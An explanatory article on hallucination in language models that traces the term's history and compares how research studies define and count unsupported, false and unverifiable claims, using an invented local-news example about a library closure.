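# Hallucination in Generated Text: Unsupported Claims, Factual Error and Political Slant

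## What does it mean for a language model to hallucinate?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is generated content that the relevant evidence does not support. The term applies mostly to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. A model summarising a news article may add a date that does not appear in the article. A model answering a question without a source text may name someone as the winner of a prize they never won. Researchers disagree about which evidence counts as relevant, and some object to the word "hallucination".

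### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For example, the translation software in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) split the surname Elabdellaoui into six tokens: *E*, *lab*, *d*, *ell*, *a* and *oui*. At each step, the model takes in the text so far, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, and adds it to the text.

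If *x* is the text the model receives and *y* the string of *T* tokens it produces, the probability of the whole output is the product of the single steps:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

The probability a language model assigns to each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. The formula for that probability has no term for whether the finished sentence is true.

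The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty. After many rounds, the model is very good at continuing text plausibly. Training also stores a lot of information in the weights, because the word after "the capital of France is" is much easier to predict if they encode the answer.

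The second stage, post-training, adjusts the model with feedback. OpenAI described a simple version on its launch page for ChatGPT. Human trainers talked with the chatbot, and the company selected some of the chatbot's messages, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then tuned the chatbot to score well. OpenAI also acknowledged there was "currently no source of truth" in this kind of training.

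A language model can draw information from its weights and from the text in its input. In a grounded task it must answer from a supplied source, such as an article to summarise, while in a closed-book task it has no source or search and must rely on its weights. The information in the weights goes out of date. *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), Facebook AI's announcement of a chatbot of that name, pointed out that older models still placed the American football player Tom Brady at the New England Patriots, although he had since won a Super Bowl with Tampa Bay. The new chatbot searched the internet and added what it found to the model's input before the model replied. This kind of retrieval turns a closed-book question into something close to a grounded one.

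The separation is never complete, because a model given an article can still draw on what it learned in training. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compares several systems' summaries of a BBC story about the London mayoral election. One summary included the year, 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the story.

### The Mill Lane report

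A made-up example will make this easier to follow. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

> The town council has voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Lane library. Councillor Reyes expects the closure to save £90,000 a year.

Suppose also that the reporter made a mistake, and that the real vote was 8 to 3. Someone gives the report to a language model, asks for a summary, and gets:

> Councillors voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Lane library, with an expected saving of £90,000 a year. The library will close in March.

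The report supports every part of the first sentence, including the vote count, which is faithful to the source even though the source is wrong. The second sentence adds a March closing date that the report neither gives nor implies. News stories about closures often mention a date, so a sentence like this is a likely continuation. In a grounded task, it is a hallucination even if the library does close in March, because the model had no evidence for the date.

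Anyone who has the report can find the problem in a few seconds by comparing the two texts. For most of the time that researchers have applied the word "hallucination" to text, people found hallucinations this way.

### Where the word came from

At first, engineers wanted networks to hallucinate. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to build a network that would clean up fingerprint images, where sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray marks bridge the gaps between them. He planned two stages. In the first, which he called hallucination, the network would learn to turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, so that it had the right "vocabulary" of outputs. In the second, he would modify the network until a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to the original.

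*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) also used the word approvingly. It described a program that enlarged tiny pictures of faces, some only 12 by 16 pixels, to 96 by 128. For each spot in the picture, the program searched a collection of sharp photographs for the face that looked most similar there at low resolution, and used that face's fine detail. The extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade wrote. Eyebrows and lips came out clearly although the input held little evidence of them. This worked because faces are much alike. The same method did worse than ordinary interpolation on miscellaneous photographs, mostly of outdoor scenes.

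Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the enlargement added no new information, but they expected that a person who saw the large picture would be "much more confident" about whether they had seen the face before. Extra confidence without extra information was a selling point for a tool that sharpens photographs, but it is a concern in a news summary.

The unfavourable sense was in use in research on text by 2017. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, had neural networks write basketball reports from tables of statistics. One report included the phrase "in front of their home crowd", which is typical of basketball reports but was wrong and had no basis in the table. They wrote that the model "hallucinates factual statements". They also built an automatic check that extracted facts from each report and looked for them in the table. It found a match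 for about 72% of the facts in the best neural system's reports, against 99% for a crude program that filled numbers into fixed sentences. The neural system nevertheless scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written text, by 14.5 to 6.8.

Machine translation had the same problem in the same year, sometimes in a more extreme form. Koehn and Knowles gave several systems a German sentence from film subtitles, *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"). A neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." Another, trained on software manuals and similar text, produced "Switches to paused." Both outputs are decent English but have nothing to do with the German. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from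 the source material", and reported that a simple search was enough to find them. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, defined hallucinations as translations that are "fluent but unrelated to the source".

Summarisation needed a finer test, because most bad summaries are at least partly related to their articles. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it had any span of words that the input document did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document counted as supported. They took 500 BBC articles and had three people judge each one-sentence summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. For example, in summarising the London election story, one system turned Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate, into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", newly elected mayor. The systems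 were small by later standards, and the 70% figure is no guide to current models, though the definition has lasted better.

### When there is no source to compare with

All of these definitions assume the model works from a source, such as a table, a German sentence or a news article. Maynez and colleagues explicitly set aside open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, because it "requires the model to hallucinate text". Invention is part of that task, so it can't count as an error.

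A conversation is open-ended, and a chatbot usually has no document to stick to, but people ask it factual questions and expect factual answers. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) extended the term "hallucination" to chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They cited Maynez and colleagues for the "well known" problem of hallucination, and described it as the generation of "plausible looking statements that are factually incorrect". This definition compares a statement with the facts, whereas Maynez and colleagues had asked whether a document supported it.

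An example from Shuster and colleagues shows how much harder checking became. Someone asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, about the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho. The reply said he was a former Go champion and listed a string of conference posts and paper awards. There was no article to check the reply against, so Shuster and colleagues asked Professor Cho which statements were false.

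The new sense soon reached the public. Facebook AI explained in July 2021 that chatbots "hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently state incorrect information. In August 2022, a commenter on Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022) quoted the help page for the next BlenderBot, which similarly defined a hallucination as the bot confidently saying "something that is not true". When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Two months later, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) said that the program had "no yardstick for assessing accuracy".

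The people checking the answers also had to choose what evidence to check them against. In the Mill Lane example, suppose someone asks a model how the council voted without attaching the report, and the model answers "7 to 4". The answer will pass if the checker uses the newspaper but fail if the checker uses the council's minutes. Checkers didn't face this choice in the summarising task because the task fixed the evidence.

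A closed-book answer is also judged against sources the model could not see when it answered. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answers Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. It had to rely on its weights because it had no access to the official Nobel records, which settle the question. Murakami is a famous novelist, so the answer is plausible, and someone who does not know the winner would have little reason to check it.

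Hallucinations make a system less reliable not only because they are errors but also because they are plausible, which makes them hard to notice. Older translation software made many mistakes, but readers could often spot them. Koehn and Knowles compared an older system with a neural one on a German phrase about police closing in on a man. The verb, *einkesselte*, was not in either system's training data. The older system left it in German, so an English reader could see that something had gone wrong. The neural system wrote that police "stabbed him", which gave readers no reason to check the original, and those who knew no German could not have checked it anyway.

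Maynez and colleagues also found all the summaries of the London story "topical and fluent", including the one that mentions Nigel Goldsmith. The model produces supported and unsupported sentences in the same way, one probable token after another, and nothing in that process marks the sentences that lack evidence. "The library will close in March" is as short, specific and matter-of-fact as the sentence about the vote. Someone who has only the summary has no reason to doubt one more than the other, so they would have to check both to find the invented date.

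## How do hallucination, factual error and unverifiable content differ?

In the Mill Lane example, the summary repeated the newspaper's mistake about the vote (7 to 4 instead of 8 to 3) and added a closing date. To tell these two kinds of fault apart, a checker has to ask whether the source supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and whether the statement is true, false or impossible to settle. Any answer about the source can go with any answer about truth, which makes nine combinations.

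Suppose that the imaginary town's library opened in 1931 and will close in June, and that neither date is in the report.

| | True | False | Nobody can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The report supports it** | The council voted to close the library. | The vote was 7 to 4. | Councillor Reyes expects the closure to save £90,000 a year. |
| **The report contradicts it** | The vote was 8 to 3. | The council voted to keep the library. | Councillor Reyes expects the closure to save nothing. |
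| **The report does neither** | The library opened in 1931. | The library will close in March. | Councillor Reyes wanted the closure because of an old grudge against the librarian. |

The right-hand column needs some explanation. A reporter can find out what Reyes said about the savings, but not what Reyes privately expects. In practice most checkers would rely on Reyes's public statements and treat the sentence about £90,000 as true. They couldn't do that with the claim about a grudge, because Reyes has never mentioned one.

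In a grounded task, a hallucination is anything in the middle or bottom row, while a factual error is anything in the "False" column. "The council voted to keep the library" and "The library will close in March" are both. "The vote was 7 to 4" is only a factual error, and "The vote was 8 to 3" is only a hallucination. A model is marked down for answering 8 to 3, even though that number is right, because it misleads someone who wants to know what the paper printed, although it is the better answer for someone who wants to know how the council voted.

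Whether a claim is "unverifiable" depends on what evidence the checker may use. A checker with only the newspaper report can't verify anything in the bottom row, including the true opening date. A checker who also has the town's records can check both dates, but not the grudge. Studies use the word for both situations, so a percentage of unverifiable sentences means little unless the reader knows what evidence the checkers had. A closed-book task has no source text, so only the table's columns apply.

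Real systems also produce sentences that fit the grid. For *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) took questions from a search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent and had annotators compare each sentence of the answers with the documents behind it. A different annotator then used web searches and reference works to check whether the sentence was correct. According to one answer, the E-Commerce Law makes a seller who fails to deliver pay three to ten times the purchase price. This matched the retrieved document but misstated the law. Another answer gave the energy in 100 grams of ham sausage as about 212 kcal. The documents didn't support that figure, but the annotators accepted it as correct. The dataset has 93,322 sentences, about 87% of them correct. Annotators had to label every sentence correct or incorrect, so the dataset has no category for unverifiable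 claims.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual names for the two lower rows come from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "The vote was 8 to 3" does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither states nor implies, such as the opening date or the grudge.

Maynez and colleagues defined "intrinsic" a little more broadly, to cover anything a system made out of the article's material but got wrong. One summary of the London election story called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't say whether he had ever been mayor, and they counted the phrase as intrinsic. Later writers often use the term only for contradictions, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) does.

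The study compared summaries from four systems with summaries written by BBC journalists. Three people judged each summary, marking the unsupported words and labelling them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Depending on the system, 17% to 20% of the summaries had an intrinsic hallucination and 63% to 72% had an extrinsic one.

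Of the journalists' sentences, 7% contained intrinsic hallucinations and 73% contained extrinsic ones. The extrinsic figure is high because the dataset's makers had removed each article's opening sentence and used it as the summary. A journalist who has given a full name or a date in the first sentence has little reason to repeat it, so the rest of the article may not include it. The systems had trained on about 204,000 of these article-summary pairs, so they had learned, among other things, to add details from outside the article.

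The journalists' additions were presumably true. To check the machines' additions, Maynez and colleagues asked three people to judge whether each of the 1,869 machine summaries containing a hallucination was true or false, using the article, Wikipedia and Google. The best system was built on Google's pretrained language model BERT. About 73% of its summaries contained a hallucination, and only about 8% contained one but were still true. Across all the systems, which dated from 2020, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (details missing from the article) were false.

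Even so, they did not want to forbid such details. They argued that a sports report is better if the writer understands the game, and that a summary may likewise draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true. They acknowledged that researchers did not agree on this.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed. *Large Language Models Hallucination* keeps the older sense, in which extrinsic content can be accurate, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the word for output that is "factually incorrect with respect to real-world knowledge". The older sense covers the bottom row of the grid, and the newer one covers the "False" column. "The library opened in 1931" is therefore an extrinsic hallucination in the older sense but not a hallucination in the newer one.

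### Hallucinated but true

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) measured how often unsupported details in summaries are true. They extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 summaries that BART, a pretrained model, generated from BBC articles. Annotators checked each detail against the article and, if the article didn't support it, searched for it online. The article supported about 68% of the details. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and, by the annotators' rules, not factual, and 2% misused something from the article.

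Few readers would complain about one typical true addition. An article about asylum seekers referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

Cao and colleagues then built a program to separate the true additions from the false ones. It relies on two probabilities for each detail *e*, where *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the article:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=P(e\mid c),\qquad p_{\text{post}}(e)=P(e\mid c,S)$$

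One language model estimates the probability of a detail from the rest of the summary alone, and another also uses the article. The article on asylum seekers never gives Juncker's first name, but a model trained on text about European politics should give "Jean-Claude" a much higher probability once it has the article. One summary wrongly named a café "Waverley", and an article offers little reason to expect a wrong name. False details tended to have low values for both probabilities. True details that were missing from the article mostly had a high second probability, as supported details did.

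To classify a new detail, the program finds the 20 labelled details with the most similar values and uses the majority label. It also takes into account whether the detail appears in the article. It told factual details from non-factual ones about 91% of the time. Simply checking whether the detail appeared in the article was right only 81% of the time, because that method treats every added detail as false.

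About half of BART's unsupported details were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that less than a tenth of extrinsic hallucinations were true in summaries of articles from the same BBC collection. BART was a stronger system, which may explain part of the gap, but Maynez and colleagues also judged whole sentences rather than individual details, so one wrong detail made a sentence false. The summary that correctly added the year 2016 to the London story also named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", so it counts as false. Counted by detail, the same sentence would have one true addition and one false one.

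In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) labelled newer models' claims for both faithfulness and truth. Four models each answered 76 questions, with three Wikipedia passages to help them. OpenAI's GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search judged whether the passages supported each claim and whether the claim was true. People then rechecked every claim labelled false or unverifiable.

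The largest set, 1,782 claims, came from a small version of Meta's Llama. The passages did not support 63% of these claims, yet 91% of the 1,782 were true, about 6% were false and 3% were unverifiable. Even if every false or unverifiable claim was unsupported, about 86% of the unsupported claims must have been true.

The instructions asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so the 63% is not a natural rate. Some of the questions were also fairly easy, such as how solar power generates electricity, and all four models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The three studies together don't show that models are improving. But a model that knows more about the world will probably be right more often when it goes beyond its source, which makes "unsupported" a less reliable sign that a claim is false.

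### Hard cases

Inference causes the most trouble, because readers infer different things from the same text. "7 to 4" implies that eleven people voted, but not that Reyes was one of the seven, though most readers would assume so. Ma and colleagues give the example of a document that says the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and an answer that says George Orwell wrote it in 1949. He wrote it in 1948. A careful reader would notice that the document gives only the publication date, but a quick reader would say it supports the answer.

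In one example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the passage said that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model wrote that this was the best time to harvest them. A program that scores support from 0 to 1 gave the claim 0.61. More than 40% of the claims from the two models they examined scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Two annotators judging the same 100 claims agreed on truth for 87 and on support for 78, although the two kinds of agreement were about equal after correcting for chance. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with labelled hallucinations, has a separate category, "questionable", for passages that people judge differently.

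A sentence can become false over time even though its source still supports it. If the council changes its mind next year, "The library is due to close" will become false, but the old report will still support it. Ma and colleagues list outdated documents among the reasons a faithful sentence can be incorrect. The problem can also arise within a study. Fadeeva and colleagues supplied passages from the 2018 edition of Wikipedia but judged truth by up-to-date sources, so a model could in principle repeat a passage accurately and still be wrong. *HalluLens* (2025), which compares output with the user's input and the training data, would call an out-of-date answer a factual error, not a hallucination.

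Asking whether an opinion is true often makes no sense. No town record can show that closing the library is a mistake, for example. A checker can still ask whether anyone in the source holds that opinion, and whether the output makes clear whose it is. A summary of the Mill Lane report that says "The closure will save £90,000 a year" is unsupported, though the error is easy to miss, because the report only supports the claim that Reyes expects that saving.

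Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error when they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. The tools restated a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about the app's dangers. They also described documents in ways the text did not support, such as by calling an article "written for a general audience". Invented names and numbers were not the main problem. Hagar and colleagues started with an existing list of hallucination types but put nearly all the hallucinations they found under "miscellaneous". Twelve of the 40 responses contained a hallucination, but a single annotator judged them all, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how common they are.

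A hedge weakens a claim but doesn't necessarily support it. "The library may close in March" is hard to prove wrong, but the report still doesn't mention March. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about photographs and told annotators not to mark phrases like "it looks like", reasoning that models should express uncertainty. They did want annotators to mark any unhedged factual claim that the photograph couldn't confirm. Exempting hedges seems reasonable for a blurry picture, but it works less well for phrases such as "is seen as", which Hagar and colleagues also came across, because they sound cautious without identifying who holds the view.

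Fiction is easier to classify if the user asked for it, because invention is then part of the task. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations for training detectors, excludes "artistic or creative fiction" from what it calls fabrication. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of nine tasks, leaves out creative tasks and requests for opinions. Mixed requests are harder. Someone who asks for a speech against the library's closure wants the model to invent the phrasing, but probably not the number of people who use the library.

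### How annotation schemes treat unverifiable content

A hallucination rate can depend heavily on how one counts sentences that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, as *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) shows. The paper describes a program trained to label sentences in three steps. The program first checks whether a sentence contains a checkable fact, and labels it "No Fact" if not. Otherwise it searches a reference document for the relevant points, and then compares the sentence with them. It labels the sentence "No Hallucination" if the document supports it, "Contradictory Hallucination" if the document contradicts it, and "Unverifiable Hallucination" if the document does neither. The program and its earlier versions labelled most of a dataset of about 822,000 sentences this way.

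To compare models, Gu and colleagues reduce the four labels to two. Contradictory and unverifiable sentences both count as hallucinated, and the rate for an answer is their share of all its sentences:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{n_{\text{contradictory}}+n_{\text{unverifiable}}}{n_{\text{all sentences}}}$$

Suppose the reference document is the Mill Lane report and a model answers: "The council voted to close the library. The vote was 8 to 3. The library opened in 1931. Libraries are wonderful places." The second sentence contradicts the report, the report doesn't mention the opening date, and the last sentence has no fact to check. The rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%, for an answer that contains nothing false. Leaving out the last sentence raises the rate to 67%, because the denominator includes sentences without facts. Gu and colleagues also used the rate to choose the best of several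 candidate answers, so an answer with harmless padding can beat the same answer without it.

Other studies make other choices:

| Study | Evidence | Content the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A reference document | Has its own label, then counts as hallucination |
| Cao and colleagues | The article, then a web search | Counts as non-factual |
| Mickus and colleagues | A photograph | Counts as hallucination |
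| *HAD* | Knowledge of the world | Counts as fabrication, a type of hallucination |
| Fadeeva and colleagues, on truth | Up-to-date web sources | Drops out of the evaluation |

Research on web browsers' news summaries shows the effect of merging contradicted and unverifiable sentences. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet. A language model split the summaries into sentences and compared each with the article. In an average summary, 82.8% of the sentences were supported by the article, 2.5% contradicted it and 14.7% could not be verified from it. Xia and colleagues call the 82.8% "accuracy", which counts both contradicted and unverifiable sentences as inaccurate.

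By that measure, 23.4% of Chrome's sentences were unsupported, twice Edge's 11.7%. But the articles contradicted only 3.3% of Chrome's sentences and 1.8% of Edge's. Most of the gap comes from sentences that could not be verified from the articles, which made up 20.1% of Chrome's and 9.9% of Edge's. Chrome may add more background, and the labels can't show whether that background is true because they are based only on a comparison with the article. When Xia and colleagues read 90 of the summaries themselves, they rarely found fabrication. Most of the problems were loose wording or extra information.

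Merging these categories also hides what a reader would have to do about an error. If a sentence contradicts the article, the reader can correct it from the article. If it adds a closing date, the reader has to check another source, perhaps the council's minutes. If it makes a claim about a grudge, there may be no source that can confirm or refute it.

There are still decent reasons to merge the categories. A user who asks only for a summary of an article can reasonably complain about both kinds of sentence. Contradictions can also be too rare to study separately. Fadeeva and colleagues put them under a single "unfaithful" label because they made up less than 5% of the data. Judging whether an addition is true is also slow and error-prone. When GPT-4o labeled a claim false or unverifiable in that study, it was right only about 40% of the time, so people had to recheck those claims.

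Leaving unverifiable claims out of the count avoids calling them false. But a model could then fill its answers with claims about councillors' private motives without lowering its score, since nobody can show that any of them is wrong.

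## Why do researchers define hallucination differently?

To count hallucinations, researchers must decide what to compare the output with. People who test summarisers have the source article, but people who test chatbots often have only a question, so they must pick a reference, such as an encyclopedia, the model's training data or an expert's opinion. This choice can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and someone asks it where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might accept it as true.

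### Five definitions and six sentences

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) gives the definition closest to the early work on summaries. It calls text hallucinated if it is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", so the text is checked against its source.

Huang and colleagues widened the definition in a later survey because people often use language models without a source text. As *HalluLens* describes their scheme, a factuality hallucination contradicts known facts or invents new ones, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or is logically inconsistent. Surveys differ on what this definition covers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sums it up as "plausible yet non-factual content", which leaves out faithfulness hallucinations.

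*HalluLens*, written mostly by researchers at Meta, argues that Huang and colleagues confused hallucination with factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world. It defines hallucination only in relation to what the model had access to. Intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the user's input, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data.

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement without "qualifying language" that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. The "unverified" condition is strict because it covers any claim without a source, or with a source that doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

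Liu and colleagues don't choose a reference at all. They ask whoever runs the test to specify one, in four parts:

- The reference world, *W*, is whatever decides what is true. Formally it consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations can occur. In practice it may be a document, a database or a chessboard.
- The view, *V*, is the part of that world the model can see.
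- The conflict policy, *P*, settles which source wins if two disagree.
- The truth function, *T*, labels each claim true, false or unknown.

If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *C(y)* the set of separate claims in the output, then

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

A single false claim is enough to count as hallucination, but unknown claims don't count. In the Mill Lane example, *W* could be the newspaper report, *V* could be the whole report, and *P* could be a rule that the report overrides anything the model learned in training. "The vote was 8 to 3" is then false, while "The library will close in March" is unknown because the report gives no date.

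The table below applies all five definitions to sentences from a model's summary of the report. As before, the report gives the vote as 7 to 4 but the real vote was 8 to 3, and the library opened in 1931 and will close in June. For *HalluLens*, suppose the model's training data include the opening date but nothing about the closing month or the grudge. "Yes" means the sentence is a hallucination.

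| Sentence | Ji | Huang | *HalluLens* | Norman | Liu, with the report as reference | Liu, with the town's records as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library. | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The vote was 7 to 4. | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The vote was 8 to 3. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The library opened in 1931. | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
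| The library will close in March. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reyes wanted the closure because of an old grudge. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Hallucinations** | **4** | **4** | **3** | **6** | **1** | **2** |

Depending on the definition, the same six sentences contain from one to six hallucinations. Definitions that give the same total can still disagree about what counts. Ji and Huang both count four, but Ji includes the true opening date and Huang includes the newspaper's mistake instead.

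Some of these verdicts are debatable. The Norman column has so many entries because none of the sentences cites a source. If the expert could vouch for a claim by looking it up in the town's records, the count would drop to three. The definition of intrinsic hallucination in *HalluLens* also covers content that the input merely fails to support. On that reading, the opening date would count as an intrinsic hallucination even though the model had learned it in training.

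Liu and colleagues present their definition as one that contains the earlier ones, but the table suggests that it does so only with an extra rule. Ji's definition covers added details, whereas Liu's truth function would normally label them unknown. The tester can get Ji's result by declaring the report complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues include a rule of this kind in an example about a company's earnings, where they treat the article as "complete and authoritative", though none of the claims they check there is an added detail. With that rule, the count for the Mill Lane report rises from one to four and matches Ji's, but a true statement, "The library opened in 1931", is labelled "false".

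The last column also, oddly, counts "7 to 4" as an error, even though the model copied it correctly from the only document it had. The view, *V*, shows that the model couldn't see the town's records, but this doesn't change the classification.

### A falsehood the model learned in training

The difference between the definitions is clearest when a model repeats a common false belief. Suppose dozens of websites say the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for the Mill Lane library, but the town's records show that the council did. A model trained on those websites answers "Andrew Carnegie" when asked who paid.

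Huang and colleagues would call this a factuality hallucination, because it contradicts a known fact. Norman and colleagues would also call it a hallucination if their expert knew the records. It also fits the definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which covers any "confident incorrect response". For Liu and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the tester chose the town's records or the websites as the reference world. Ji's definition is little help because there is no supplied source, although Liu and colleagues note that later researchers often stretched "source" to include general knowledge of the world.

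*HalluLens* is the clear exception. It does not count output as a hallucination if "any part of the training data" supports it, so the Carnegie answer is only a factual error. One argument for this rule is that researchers can in principle settle what a model's data contain, whereas an outside authority on truth can be hard to find and controversial. The other is that the two problems need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure, but that adds nothing to its knowledge. A factual error may instead be fixed by supplying better documents. The Carnegie case fits the second argument quite well, because a model trained on the same claim dozens of times has no obvious reason to be unsure, so training it to express uncertainty probably wouldn't help.

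But someone who repeats the Carnegie story in a speech will be just as wrong whichever label researchers choose. The "any part" standard is also so easy to meet that a single forum post would keep a false rumour from counting as a hallucination. *HalluLens* also exempts controversial statements if the training data contain supporting evidence, and a large collection of web text probably contains some support for both sides of most political disputes.

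This definition is hard to test because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. *HalluLens* assumes that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia, and takes some of its questions from Wikipedia articles. Other questions, which no training data could answer, ask about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which one model described as known for its "unique collections". The bookshop question works well because a model can't have read about a shop that never existed. The Wikipedia questions are less convincing. A model that repeats the Carnegie story would fail if Wikipedia had the correct version, even though the model's own training data support the answer. This part of the test therefore resembles the factuality tests that *HalluLens* tries to avoid.

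### Experts, hedges and misleading truths

Relying on an expert avoids the need to see inside a model, but it brings other problems, as Norman and colleagues found. They collected answers to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical complaints from two experts, a political consultant who co-wrote the paper and a physician, and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A program then rated every answer on 12 measures, including how many factual claims it made and how often it referred to evidence, and an overall hallucination score.

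The physician's answers, which made many factual claims but cited no sources, scored considerably worse than the model's. When asked what sources he would give if he had to, the physician replied, "med school." Norman and colleagues concluded that the measures were at fault, which is surely right, but their own definition has the same weakness. It counts a claim without a source as unverified, and doctors don't normally give patients references. It also doesn't specify what to do if experts disagree. The study had only one expert for each field, so it could not detect such disagreement.

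Definitions also differ in how they treat hedged statements. Norman and colleagues exempt statements with suitable qualifying language, such as a warning that symptoms could have another cause. Liu and colleagues would treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and would exclude it unless the model gives something testable, such as a probability of 70%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* goes furthest by defining a hallucination as a confident error, so "I don't know" can never be one. Only 35% of the recent papers it reviewed use such a definition. The paper also re-evaluates 14 methods for dealing with hallucination on two language models. It finds that the methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty, and that they gave higher hallucination scores to admissions of ignorance than to confident errors. A developer who relied on such a method could penalise a model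 for admitting what it doesn't know.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* proposes a definition with a probability threshold for detecting hallucinations, but someone still has to judge where to set the threshold.

Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, questions whether a yes-or-no definition can work. One of his examples is a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Checking each sentence separately against the statistics would find no error, yet most readers would conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call anything that leads readers to a false belief a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition is closer to what matters to readers, but it makes the number of hallucinations depend on what they assume.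 In another report, readers disagreed about a claim involving a team's "frontcourt" because some understood the word to mean three players and others two.

Reiter also points out that some errors do more harm than others. If a program summarises a medical consultation and wrongly writes that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment. If it wrongly writes that the patient's wife was vomiting, the mistake probably won't affect the patient's care. A system that hallucinates more may therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are serious. None of the five definitions takes severity into account.

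They also barely cover omissions. Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist, examined existing classifications of hallucination and omission in 2024 and proposed a synthesis based on logic. In logical terms, a summary adds something if the source doesn't imply everything in the summary, and it omits something if the summary doesn't imply everything in the source. "The council voted" adds nothing to the Mill Lane report, so it wouldn't be a hallucination under Ji's definition, but it leaves out what the council decided.

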